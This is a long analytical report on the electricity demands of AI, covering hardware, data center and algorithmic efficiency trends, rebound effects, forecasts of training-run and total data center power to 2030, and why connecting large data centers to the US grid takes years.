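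Every person has to learn separately, but a company can copy a trained model millions of times. Spread over a million copies, Grok 4's training comes to 0.3 to 0.6 megawatt-hours each, about a tenth or less of what a person's brain uses in 30 years. Running the copies takes energy too, but they can use less per token than a person does. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces roughly 53 tokens in that minute, while their brain uses 1,200 joules, or about 23 joules per token. Measurements collected in *Position* put a 65-billion-parameter model at 3.5 joules per token on H100 chips. This advantage can easily disappear, because the model may need many more tokens to reach an equally good answer and the largest models use more energy per token.

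Both objections make the brain a less reliable guide to AI's energy needs, but it still shows that physics permits a system capable of human intellectual work to run on 20 watts. Forethought argues that a system could learn more efficiently than people do, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and much of the material they learn from is poor.

### AI's share of the world's electricity

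Even without more efficient chips, the world generates enough electricity for much more AI. Global demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Ember in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). The 485 TWh that data centers used was about 1.5 percent of that. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* shows a competing estimate of 788 TWh, or 2.5 percent, which includes cryptocurrency mining. AI alone used around 0.5 percent, by the estimate of Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*

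IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of world electricity demand, with AI-focused facilities tripling their use from 2025. Ritchie estimates that AI will account for about half of the 2030 total. Ostrovsky says US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade on current trends. If they ran at full power all year, they would use 876 TWh. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects the world to consume 33,600 TWh in 2030, so the US AI data centers would account for less than 3 percent.

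The IEA projects that data centers' electricity use will rise by 465 TWh over five years, less than a tenth of the growth it expects in world electricity use. Solar generation rose by about 640 TWh in 2025 alone.

A single training run could also grow much larger before it strained the world's electricity supply. With one percent of the electricity the world used in 2025, Rubin chips running at 40 percent utilization could perform about 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in a year, roughly 1,500 times as many as Grok 4's training took.

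## How fast AI is becoming more energy-efficient

AI can become more energy-efficient through better chips, lower energy losses in data centers, and methods that reach the same ability with less computation. These gains multiply, but they differ greatly in how fast they come and how long they can continue.

### More arithmetic per joule

Analysts track hardware efficiency by dividing a chip's peak speed by its power draw and comparing chips released in different years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips on 16-bit numbers doubled about every two years. The H100 performed up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule, and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 trillion. For a broader set of machine-learning GPUs, Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every three years, or grew 26 percent a year.

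Recent chips fall between the two trends. At peak speed, a data center of H100 chips uses about 1.8 picojoules per 16-bit operation, including cooling, while one of Rubin chips uses 0.63. That is a 2.8-fold improvement in roughly four years, or about 30 percent a year. Blackwell, the generation between them, performs 47 to 82 percent more operations per watt than the H100 at the same precision, according to an industry estimate cited in the Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025).

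Energy efficiency improves much more when developers also switch to lower precision. A number stored in fewer bits takes less energy to multiply and move, and Rubin uses only 0.07 picojoules for a 4-bit operation. Switching from 8-bit arithmetic on H100s to 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin chips would cut the energy per operation about 12-fold, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 87 percent a year over four years.

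Using fewer bits per number causes rounding errors. Patel and Singh explain that in models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few of the values passing through the network are around a hundred times larger than the rest, and simple 8-bit rounding handles them badly. Engineers can process those values separately at higher precision, or scale them down and adjust the parameters to compensate. But developers can't keep halving the number of bits, because only two halvings separate four bits from one.

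Without gains from lower precision, improvements in energy efficiency depend on better circuits and memory. Ordinary transistors could become perhaps 200 times more efficient before they reach physical limits.

### Less power lost to cooling and conversion

Leading data centers have a power usage effectiveness (PUE, total energy use divided by the energy used by computing equipment) of 1.08 to 1.09, according to *Position*, compared with an industry average of about 1.56. Google says its data centers use 83 percent less overhead energy than the industry average, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*.

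An average data center that matched the best ones could run about 43 percent more computing equipment on the same power. Eliminating all remaining overhead at the best sites would yield only 8 or 9 percent more computation, about as much as chips gain in three months at 40 percent a year. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that digital services grew through the 2010s without a matching rise in electricity use partly because companies moved work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud facilities. AI companies already use such facilities, so they can't save energy by moving to them.

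Better server design can save energy even at a site with an excellent PUE, because PUE counts the energy used by fans and power conversion inside servers as computing energy.

Operators can also run more servers on their existing power capacity. Servers rarely all reach their peak draw at once, so an operator can install more than the site could power at full load and slow some down when necessary. Oviedo and colleagues cite research in which such methods made room for up to 30 percent more servers. This helps most at sites that can't get a larger grid connection, but like the savings in cooling, the gain is available only once.

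### Less computation for the same ability

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than hardware efficiency because it isn't listed on a specification sheet. One method is to choose a level of ability, find the least training compute used to reach it at successive dates, and calculate how quickly that amount fell. Another is to fit a statistical model to AI models' compute, release dates and test scores. Both methods rely on a small number of AI models, often with uncertain compute estimates.

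Estimates of the yearly improvement differ widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at 1.6-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold improvement. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold yearly improvement for 2023 to 2025.

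These estimates partly measure different things. Gundlach holds the training data and model size fixed, which excludes gains from better data. Ho thinks those gains may be the larger part, because developers now filter their data heavily and write much of it with other models. The MIRI estimate covers how little computation a later model needs to match an ability that already exists. A developer who is catching up in this way can use distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation used to train the teacher. A developer trying to build the first model with some new ability has no stronger model to learn from, so the highest figures are of little use for estimating how much electricity it will take to reach general AI.

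Scale may explain much of the rest. An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* removed innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Together, the tested changes accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The paper then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at different scales. The transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

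Extrapolating to 2023 scales, they attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically, to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had 29 million parameters and, as Ho notes, the projection spans five orders of magnitude in compute. In February 2026, he also observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

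No known physical limit is close enough to show when algorithmic progress must end. The MIRI study gives a threefold gain each year as the standard estimate for 2012 to 2023, and this is a reasonable working figure for the next few years. If the evidence on scale is right, the figure would be too high for a developer whose compute stopped growing.

### Less energy per answer

Inference has seen the largest measured savings. Google reported that the energy used for its median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in one year. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to better use of hardware. But the longest and most demanding tasks have little effect on a median, so Google's average energy per request may have fallen less.

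Many of the model improvements skip some of the computation. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion per token. This reduces energy use less than it reduces arithmetic, because all the parameters must stay in memory and the chips read them in an irregular pattern.

Other techniques reduce the amount of data the chips must read. *Position* reports 3.5 joules per token for a standard 65-billion-parameter model and about 1.1 joules for a model that compresses its record of the conversation, although the second measurement also used larger batches. DeepSeek reports that its V4 model needs about 27 percent as many operations per token as V3.2, and a cache one-tenth the size. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them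 together, which makes generation two to three times faster.

Oviedo and colleagues simulated the effect of such methods across a large service. Their baseline was a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters running on H100s. They then applied one group of improvements at a time.

| Improvement | Median energy per query |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 Wh |
| Better chips and data centers | 0.16 Wh |
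| Better scheduling, caching and routing of queries | 0.11 Wh |
| Smaller, sparser and lower-precision models | 0.08 Wh |

They estimate that combining all three could reduce energy use 8- to 20-fold. They deliberately kept this range below the product of the most optimistic figures, because multiplying those would count some savings twice. Most of the techniques were already in use somewhere in 2025, so some services have already achieved part of this reduction.

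### The efficiency that constant power would require

Efficiency would have to improve much faster to stop the growth in power for training. The average power of a training run is:

power = training compute ÷ (run length × FLOP per joule)

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If it grows 4.5-fold and training runs stay the same length, FLOP per joule must also grow 4.5-fold a year to keep power constant. Efficiency would then have to double every five and a half months, whereas at 40 percent growth a year it doubles about every two years.

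| Yearly gain in FLOP per joule | Run length | Yearly growth in power |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | unchanged | 3.6-fold |
| 40% | unchanged | 3.2-fold |
| 40% | 15% longer each year | 2.8-fold |
| 87%, with lower precision | unchanged | 2.4-fold |
| 350% | unchanged | none |

Longer training runs used to offset some of the growth in power demand, because spreading the same computation over more days takes less power at any moment. Epoch AI reports that run lengths grew by 26 to 50 percent a year, but expects growth of only 10 to 20 percent a year through 2030. Many runs now last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer for a result in a field that changes so quickly.

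Even if engineers could raise efficiency 4.5-fold each year, they would use up the remaining 200-fold improvement in ordinary transistors in about three and a half years.

Algorithmic efficiency isn't in the formula because training compute grew while algorithms were improving. Developers could have used better algorithms to train equally capable models with less computation, but they trained more capable models instead. With a threefold algorithmic gain and 40 percent more efficient chips each year, the electricity needed to train a model of a given ability would fall about fourfold annually.

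### Why savings lead to more use

When a service takes less energy, people use more of it, which offsets some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Ostrovsky concludes that larger models and the additional demand they attract have outweighed AI's efficiency gains.

Longer answers alone can offset a large efficiency gain. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use about 0.7 GWh. If a tenth of them became long reasoning queries, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh. Conservative efficiency improvements would cut that to 0.8 GWh. AI companies' own use is rising too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month.

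Google's electricity demand rose 37 percent in 2025 while its data centers became more efficient, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). It had risen 27 percent the year before. Efficiency gains did not prevent this growth, but the figures don't show how much of it was caused by those gains, since demand for AI would have risen anyway.

Lower electricity costs probably explain little of the rebound in energy use from better chips. Over five years, an H100's electricity costs only about a tenth as much as the chip, so halving its electricity use would lower the combined cost by less than 5 percent. More important, a developer with a 100 MW site and a long list of experiments will use all 100 MW whatever chips it has, and more efficient chips let it run more experiments. Better algorithms have a stronger effect on price because they reduce the number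 of chips needed as well as the electricity.

### An economic model of AI's electricity use

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, studied the balance between efficiency and demand over several decades. The team, at the South Korean university KAIST, added an AI sector to GCAM, a model that links energy markets to the wider economy, and ran it for the United States. Its central equation is:

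E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

E is AI's electricity use in a given year, S is the amount of AI service in FLOP, and γ is the energy per FLOP, including cooling and other overhead. GCAM calculates S from income, prices and assumptions about how strongly demand responds to each.

Kim and colleagues project that if energy efficiency stays fixed, AI data centers will use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, or roughly a tenth of US electricity in 2050. In their "Rapid" case, efficiency doubles about every 2.3 years until 2035, or 34 percent a year. In their "Slow" case, it rises by 180 percent per decade, or about 11 percent a year. Both cases use less electricity than the fixed-efficiency baseline, but use in the Rapid case is so low that they call the result implausible and treat it only as a stress test.

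Electricity use depended far more on how demand responds to income than on how it responds to price. Varying the price elasticity (the percentage change in demand when the price changes by 1 percent) from -0.2 to -1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5 percent. In the baseline, a 1 percent rise in income increases demand for AI by 2.5 percent. Raising that to 3.5 percent increased mid-century electricity use by about 150 percent, to around 2,000 TWh, nearly half of what the whole country uses now. In the Rapid case, demand grows faster than efficiency only if the response to income is very strong, while in the Slow case a moderate response is enough.

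Kim and colleagues infer that policies based on price alone would have limited effect. That inference depends on elasticities from other industries, including internet services and Bitcoin. Their baseline income elasticity is also above the range of 1.6 to 2.0 that they draw from comparable service sectors.

A bigger weakness of the model is its slow growth in AI use. With γ fixed, electricity use can double between 2030 and 2050 only if AI services also double, which is growth of 3.5 percent a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Such growth can't continue until 2050, but a few more years of it would outweigh the efficiency gains in either case. The Rapid case looks implausible largely because it combines efficiency gains close to the recent hardware trend with very slow growth in use.

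The model also leaves out better algorithms, because it measures AI services in FLOP rather than useful results. It doesn't represent local grid limits or differences between training and inference. The most important omission for general AI could be that the model's economic growth comes from outside the AI sector, so AI cannot raise the incomes that drive demand for AI.

### Whether one large advance would be enough

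Some past forecasts of computing's electricity use were far too high. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 warning that the internet could use half of the US grid's power by 2010, when data centers used about 2 percent. They expect efficiency to moderate AI's demand in a similar way. Optimists might even hope that a single breakthrough, such as a much more efficient chip or training method, would end the power problem.

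A breakthrough in efficiency would delay the point at which energy limits progress. If power needs grow 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold gain in efficiency offsets two years of growth, and a hundredfold gain offsets four. At the slower historical rate of 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold gain offsets about three years. A new chip would take years to replace the installed ones, but developers could use a new algorithm on existing hardware almost immediately.

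A tenfold gain in efficiency would let a 1 GW site do work that had previously taken 10 GW. Developers would probably use the gain to train larger models and run more agents, so their demand for power would soon rise again, unless they ran short of money or chips or decided that their models were capable enough.

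## How much power AI may need by 2030

Some forecasts for 2030 estimate how much power a single training run will draw, the figure most relevant to how capable frontier models can become. Others estimate the total demand of all data centers in a country or the world.

### The largest training run

Growth in training compute raises the power a run needs, while more efficient hardware and longer runs offset part of the increase:

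growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year while efficiency improves by 40 percent and runs get 15 percent longer, power grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold a year. Over five years that is a 172-fold increase, which would raise 80 MW to about 14 GW.

The white paper that Epoch AI wrote with EPRI in August 2025 uses this formula. Tested on the past, with compute growing fourfold, efficiency 40 percent and run length 26 percent a year, it gives power growth of 2.27-fold. The measured rate for frontier models since 2018 is about 2.2-fold. For the years to 2030, the white paper uses these inputs:

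| Input | Yearly growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6- to 4.9-fold, most likely 4.2-fold | Trend since 2018 |
| FLOP per joule | 33 to 52 percent | Past hardware trends; the high figure adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training |
| Run length | 10 to 20 percent | Judgment that runs can't keep lengthening at the old pace |

A computer then drew random combinations from these ranges. The median result was growth of 2.6-fold a year, and 80 percent of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. The trend line stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, below the 150 MW data center where xAI trained Grok 3. At those growth rates, a single training run would need 4 to 16 GW at the start of 2030, with a median of 9.5 GW.

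The forecast rises faster than the historical trend mainly because it assumes training runs won't keep getting longer as they have. If run length grew 26 percent a year, a 100-day run would become a 400-day run within six years. Earlier research put the useful maximum at 14 to 15 months. Beyond that, a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish at the same time with a better model. If runs stop getting longer, developers need bigger clusters to keep compute growing at the same rate.

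But they might let compute grow more slowly instead, as EPRI acknowledges. The white paper therefore also extends the historical trend of 2.2-fold growth a year, which leads to about 4 GW. A separate dataset of AI supercomputers shows power growing only 1.95-fold a year. Starting from the same 80 MW, that rate would give 2.3 GW in 2030, well below the published range.

Epoch AI did not model whether anyone could supply this much electricity, and warns that the upper end may not be feasible. A 16 GW run would need more than 1 percent of US generating capacity. Money could also run short, since xAI's Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion, and at past growth rates a leading cluster would cost hundreds of billions by 2030. According to the white paper, fourfold yearly growth in compute "must slow down eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s".

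### How the forecast has held up

Data center construction has kept pace so far. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for computing equipment power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, near the low end of the forecast for training runs. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. It rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The ratio of these growth rates implies that computation per watt grew about 43 percent a year, close to the 40 percent Epoch AI found by comparing chips.

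The largest AI data center in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment draws about 1,037 MW, or roughly 1.2 GW with cooling. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The forecast implies that the largest training run at that date would draw between 340 and 570 MW, so New Carlisle would have more than enough power for it.

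Several projects that looked doubtful or ambitious in 2025 have gone ahead. EPRI listed a 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, for completion in 2026. By November its computing equipment could draw 824 MW, which means 1.0 to 1.2 GW for the whole facility. EPRI also listed Microsoft's Wisconsin campus as "possibly canceled or delayed" after a pause in construction. That campus is now the largest project that Epoch AI tracks, with 2,263 MW of computing equipment due in the second quarter of 2028. But Anthropic's 2025 prediction that frontier training would need 5 GW by 2027 looks too high, since that would take the full 2028 capacity of both the Wisconsin and New Carlisle sites.

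Growth from New Carlisle's present size to Wisconsin's planned size would mean doubling about every 16 months, not every ten. Growth may be slowing, but the difference could also reflect how Epoch AI collects its data. Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started, and a company could still begin a larger site or expand an existing one by 2028.

The growth in training compute is less clear than the growth in sites. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is still the largest public estimate, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the largest run had grown 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4's total, it would have reached about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by December 2026. A site with the computing power of a million H100s could perform nearly that much computation in 100 days at 40 percent utilization.

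Secrecy may explain part of the gap, since companies disclose little and the largest runs may have produced models they haven't released. But a company may also, as EPRI notes, build more capacity than one run needs and use it for smaller models or for customers. The growth in sites therefore shows only that developers could carry out the training runs in the forecast.

### All AI data centers together

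For AI as a whole, the white paper started from about 10 GW of capacity worldwide in 2025, assumed that half was in the United States, and projected growth in several ways. EPRI reports these results:

| Basis of the projection | Yearly growth | World, 2030 | US, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power needed by installed AI chips | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
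| Investment keeps growing at its 2025 rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Investment grows as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

From these, the white paper concluded that AI could need more than 100 GW worldwide and more than 50 GW in the United States.

The lowest projection is already out of date. It assumed that large cloud companies would raise their AI investment from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to raise that by 75 percent in 2026. That would put their 2026 investment above $700 billion, which includes some non-AI spending but is well above the $525 billion assumed for 2032.

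The white paper's starting point also proved too low. Epoch AI later estimated AI capacity at 30 GW for the end of 2025, multiplying the rated power of all AI chips sold by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. That figure is probably high as an estimate of the power in use, but if capacity grew from 30 GW at the white paper's rate of 64 percent a year, it would reach about 220 GW by the start of 2030, rather than 120 GW.

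Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW for US AI data centers at the end of the decade is double the white paper's headline figure, partly because the US now has much more than half of the world's AI computing. US capacity was about 22 GW at the end of 2025 and would reach 100 GW five years later if it grew 35 percent a year. If it doubled every year instead, it would reach about 700 GW, more than the whole country's average electricity use today. Capacity could therefore reach 100 GW even if growth slowed sharply from its 2025 pace.

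The IEA forecasts data centers' energy use rather than their power capacity, and it includes data centers that don't run AI. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency projected in November that data centers worldwide would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, twice the present level. This figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects data centers' power demand to grow faster, by 170 percent between 2025 and 2030. Starting from the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025, that would mean about 1,300 TWh.

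Blanford, Wilson and colleagues project in *Powering Intelligence* that U.S. data centers will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, or 9 to 17 percent of the country's electricity. These totals include cryptocurrency mining. They used state-level data on individual projects and varied how many of those under construction or in planning would be completed.

These forecasts can be compared by average power draw. One terawatt-hour per year equals an average draw of 0.114 GW, and the table assumes that AI data centers draw two-thirds of their capacity on average.

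| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Average draw | Yearly energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and EPRI, over 50 GW | AI, US | over 33 GW | over 290 TWh |
| Ostrovsky, up to 100 GW | AI, US | up to 67 GW | up to 580 TWh |
| Blanford and colleagues | All data centers, US | 43 to 90 GW | 380 to 790 TWh |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, over 100 GW | AI, world | over 67 GW | over 580 TWh |
| IEA | All data centers, world | 114 GW | 1,000 TWh |
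| Goldman Sachs | All data centers, world | about 150 GW | about 1,300 TWh |

The estimates disagree much less in these units than they first seem to. If AI accounts for half of data centers' electricity in 2030, as Ritchie estimates, it would use about 500 TWh under the IEA's projection. The white paper's 100 GW comes to 580 TWh. Ostrovsky's figure is harder to reconcile with the IEA's, because it would mean that US AI data centers alone use more than those 500 TWh for AI worldwide.

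The IEA's number is lower partly because the agency allows for shortages. The slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) say the agency's central outlook stays close to its 2025 one because bottlenecks in energy and technology supply limit near-term growth. They list gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging. The trend forecasts estimate what developers would want if past growth continued, while the IEA estimates what they will be able to build and run. Its figure of 1,000 TWh already reflects the shortages, so it isn't evidence that supply will be sufficient.

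The IEA's projection may also be low, judging by its own data. Reaching 1,000 TWh from 485 TWh requires growth of about 16 percent a year. Data centers' electricity demand grew 17 percent in 2025, according to the IEA, and demand from AI-focused sites grew faster. As those sites become a larger share of the total, overall growth should speed up unless AI growth slows. The IEA cautions that growth will depend on the returns investors expect from AI, and these expectations can change much faster than a power plant can be built.

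### The case that demand is overstated

Utilities learn about demand mainly from requests for power, which overstate it. A developer who wants a single 1 GW data center may approach several utilities and build wherever it can connect first. If three utilities each add the project to their forecasts, the combined forecasts include 3 GW of demand for a 1 GW project. Speculators with no tenant or chips also request power for land they hope to sell.

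Even genuine plans can add up to an implausible total. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports the IEA's finding that planned data centers in some of the main growth markets would need more power than those markets' entire current peak demand. Fewer than 100 large AI projects account for 50 GW, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Blanford and colleagues advise planners to treat announced capacity as an indicator of the project pipeline, not a forecast of peak demand. Sites fill up gradually, and some will generate their own power or cut their use when the grid is strained.

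The sceptics can also point to history. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, helped refute the 1999 warning that the internet would soon use half of US electricity. He and his colleagues later found that the world's data centers did more than six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 while using only about 6 percent more electricity. Amory Lovins, a co-founder of the energy institute RMI, warns that utilities could repeat the earlier mistake and build power plants for AI customers who never arrive.

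These are good reasons to distrust a utility's list of requests, but they apply less to forecasts based on chips. Companies don't pay for the same chip more than once, and a company that has spent $30,000 on one has a strong reason to run it. AI companies also can't repeat the energy savings of the 2010s, because they already use efficient facilities.

Recent forecasts have been too low more often than too high. Blanford and colleagues raised EPRI's 2024 projections by about 60 percent after 18 months of record construction. The white paper's figure of 10 GW for worldwide AI capacity was out of date within months. The record since 2023 gives little reason to assume that forecasters have overcorrected, although they may now do so, especially if they treat the boom of 2025 and 2026 as normal.

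Sceptics have a stronger case against the forecast for a single training run than against the forecast for total demand. Total demand can rise quickly while the largest run stays well below the trend, if developers gain more from using compute for research, reinforcement learning on smaller models, or serving customers. The public evidence on training compute since Grok 4 is consistent with this.

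### Which assumptions matter most

AI's total power demand in 2030 will depend mostly on how fast capacity grows. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, worldwide capacity would reach 100 GW by the end of 2030 if it grew 27 percent a year, 160 GW at 40 percent, and more than 350 GW at 64 percent. By comparison, raising average use from two-thirds of capacity to 80 percent would increase electricity consumption by only a fifth.

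The table shows how the power needed for the largest training run depends on each input. It starts from 80 MW in January 2025 and varies one input at a time across the white paper's range. The others stay at annual growth of 4.2-fold in compute, 42 percent in efficiency and 15 percent in run length, which together give 9 GW at the start of 2030.

| Input changed | Yearly growth | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
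| Training compute | 3.6-fold | 4.2 GW |
| Training compute | 4.9-fold | 19.5 GW |
| Hardware efficiency | 52% | 6.4 GW |
| Hardware efficiency | 33% | 12.5 GW |
| Run length | 20% | 7.3 GW |
| Run length | 10% | 11.2 GW |

The power estimate varies almost fivefold across the range for compute growth, about twofold across the range for efficiency, and by about half across the range for run length. The range for compute growth may also be too narrow, because it reflects uncertainty about the past trend but not the chance that the trend will break. The largest run in 2030 would need only 1.7 GW if compute grew threefold a year until then, and Microsoft's Wisconsin campus could supply that alone. A 9 GW run would need more than the capacity of the largest American power plant, which Ostrovsky puts at around 7 GW, and developers would probably have to spread it across several sites.

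## How a data center gets connected to the grid, and why it takes years

Developers usually build a data center in 18 to 36 months, but the grid work around it often takes 5 to 10 years, as Song, Kong and colleagues report in *From Grid to Chip* (2026). The total wait depends heavily on location. They give lead times of 2.5 years in Dallas, 5 in Atlanta, 7 in Virginia, and 10 in Amsterdam and Tokyo.

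### Connecting a 1 GW data center

Utilities call a customer this big a "large load". *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) describes seven steps for connecting one, but only a minority of US utilities have a process that includes all seven. Most utilities designed their process for customers smaller than 50 to 100 MW.

A developer who wants 1 GW of power first discusses the site and schedule with the local utility. The developer then files an application with a deposit, a plan for how demand will grow, and technical models of its equipment. Before starting the main study, the utility checks for obvious obstacles, such as the lack of a suitable high-voltage line nearby.

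In a power-flow study, engineers simulate how electricity would divide among the lines and check that nothing overheats and that voltages stay within limits. They also check that the grid would keep working if a line or power plant failed. Suppose three lines feed the area, each able to carry 800 MW, and existing customers use 900 MW at the yearly peak. The data center would raise the peak to 1,900 MW, below the lines' combined 2,400 MW. But if one line failed, the other two could carry only 1,600 MW, leaving the area 300 MW short. The utility would have to add a line before it could promise the site full service.

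Engineers also study faults, such as lightning striking a line. A fault can release a huge current, which circuit breakers must cut off before it destroys equipment. A data center's own generators can add to that current, so the utility may need stronger breakers.

Engineers also simulate the moments after a fault. In July 2024, an ordinary fault in Northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost more than 1,500 MW of demand. Utilities' models had not captured this switch to backup power. A sudden loss of demand can be as dangerous as a sudden loss of supply, because generators briefly produce more than customers use. Developers also often supply technical data late or change their plans, which forces engineers to repeat studies.

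The utility next designs the necessary equipment and estimates its cost. In this example, the equipment would include a substation at the site, a connecting line and a fourth line into the area. The cost of equipment that serves only the data center is fairly easy to assign, but the cost of the fourth line is harder because other customers would use it too and could be left paying for it if the developer cancels.

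Rules for dividing these costs are still unsettled. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* finds that only two regional grid operators, PJM and SPP, might meet federal standards on dividing them. A Cornell University study estimated that data centers paid only 38 percent ($3.12 billion of $8.25 billion) of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth on four grids in 2025 (described in Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Disputes over such costs can go to regulators or courts, so *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) lists clear pricing rules among the ways to connect data centers faster.

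Once both sides sign an agreement, the utility builds the upgrades, tests the connection and switches on the power (energization). Many of these stages happen in sequence, so the delays add up. For example, if a utility waits for a signed agreement before ordering a transformer, the transformer's delivery time adds to the time already spent on studies.

### Connecting a power plant

Power plants have their own queue. For a 1 GW gas plant, engineers study whether the grid can carry the plant's output away, rather than deliver power to the site. In most of the country, a regional grid operator runs these studies under a standard process that FERC, the federal energy regulator, introduced in 2003. Data centers have no equivalent national process.

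After the first full study, the operator estimates the cost of grid upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. Nearly 40 percent of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Developers who stay receive a more detailed design and a second estimate before they sign an agreement.

Most published figures about "the queue" describe power plants and storage, including these:

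| Period | Median wait for plants that opened | Capacity waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | under 20 months | – |
| 2023 | 55 months | about 2,600 GW |
| 2025 | 66 months | 2,061 GW |
| First half of 2026 | 58 months | 1,919 GW |

The waits for 2005 and 2023 come from Works in Progress, and the later ones come from Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compiled the queue totals for 2023 and 2025, which the American Public Power Association reports. The 2026 total comes from Interconnection.fyi.

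The queue has shrunk by about a quarter since its peak, but the median wait is still slightly longer than in 2023. Rule changes take years to affect the median, because a plant that opened in early 2026 typically applied in 2021. Withdrawals are better evidence of improvement. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months in 2024, so they held up other projects for less time.

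Most of the waiting capacity will never be built. Of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had been withdrawn. At the same completion rate, the 1,919 GW now waiting would yield about 250 GW. The total could be higher because gas plants make up a growing share of the queue and are completed more often than solar or wind projects.

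Data centers depend on this queue even though they aren't in it. If a region doesn't have enough generation to meet peak demand, a data center there may have to wait for new power plants as well as a new line.

### Why the queues became so long

Grid operators traditionally studied requests in the order they arrived. This seemed fair in the early 2000s, when the grid had plenty of spare capacity, but it left projects that were ready to build waiting behind others with no land or customers. An early place in the queue was valuable and cost little, so developers applied before they had firm plans. Many applied at several locations because they could learn the cost of connecting only by requesting a study.

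Data center developers now do the same. In March 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had more than 410 GW of large loads in its queue, almost five times the grid's record demand of 85.9 GW, set in August 2024. Data centers made up nearly 88 percent of the projects. In May, the Texas utility Oncor had more than 180 GW in its queue, according to Kahrl and Frick. Nobody could build all of this within a few years, but engineers must still sort through the requests.

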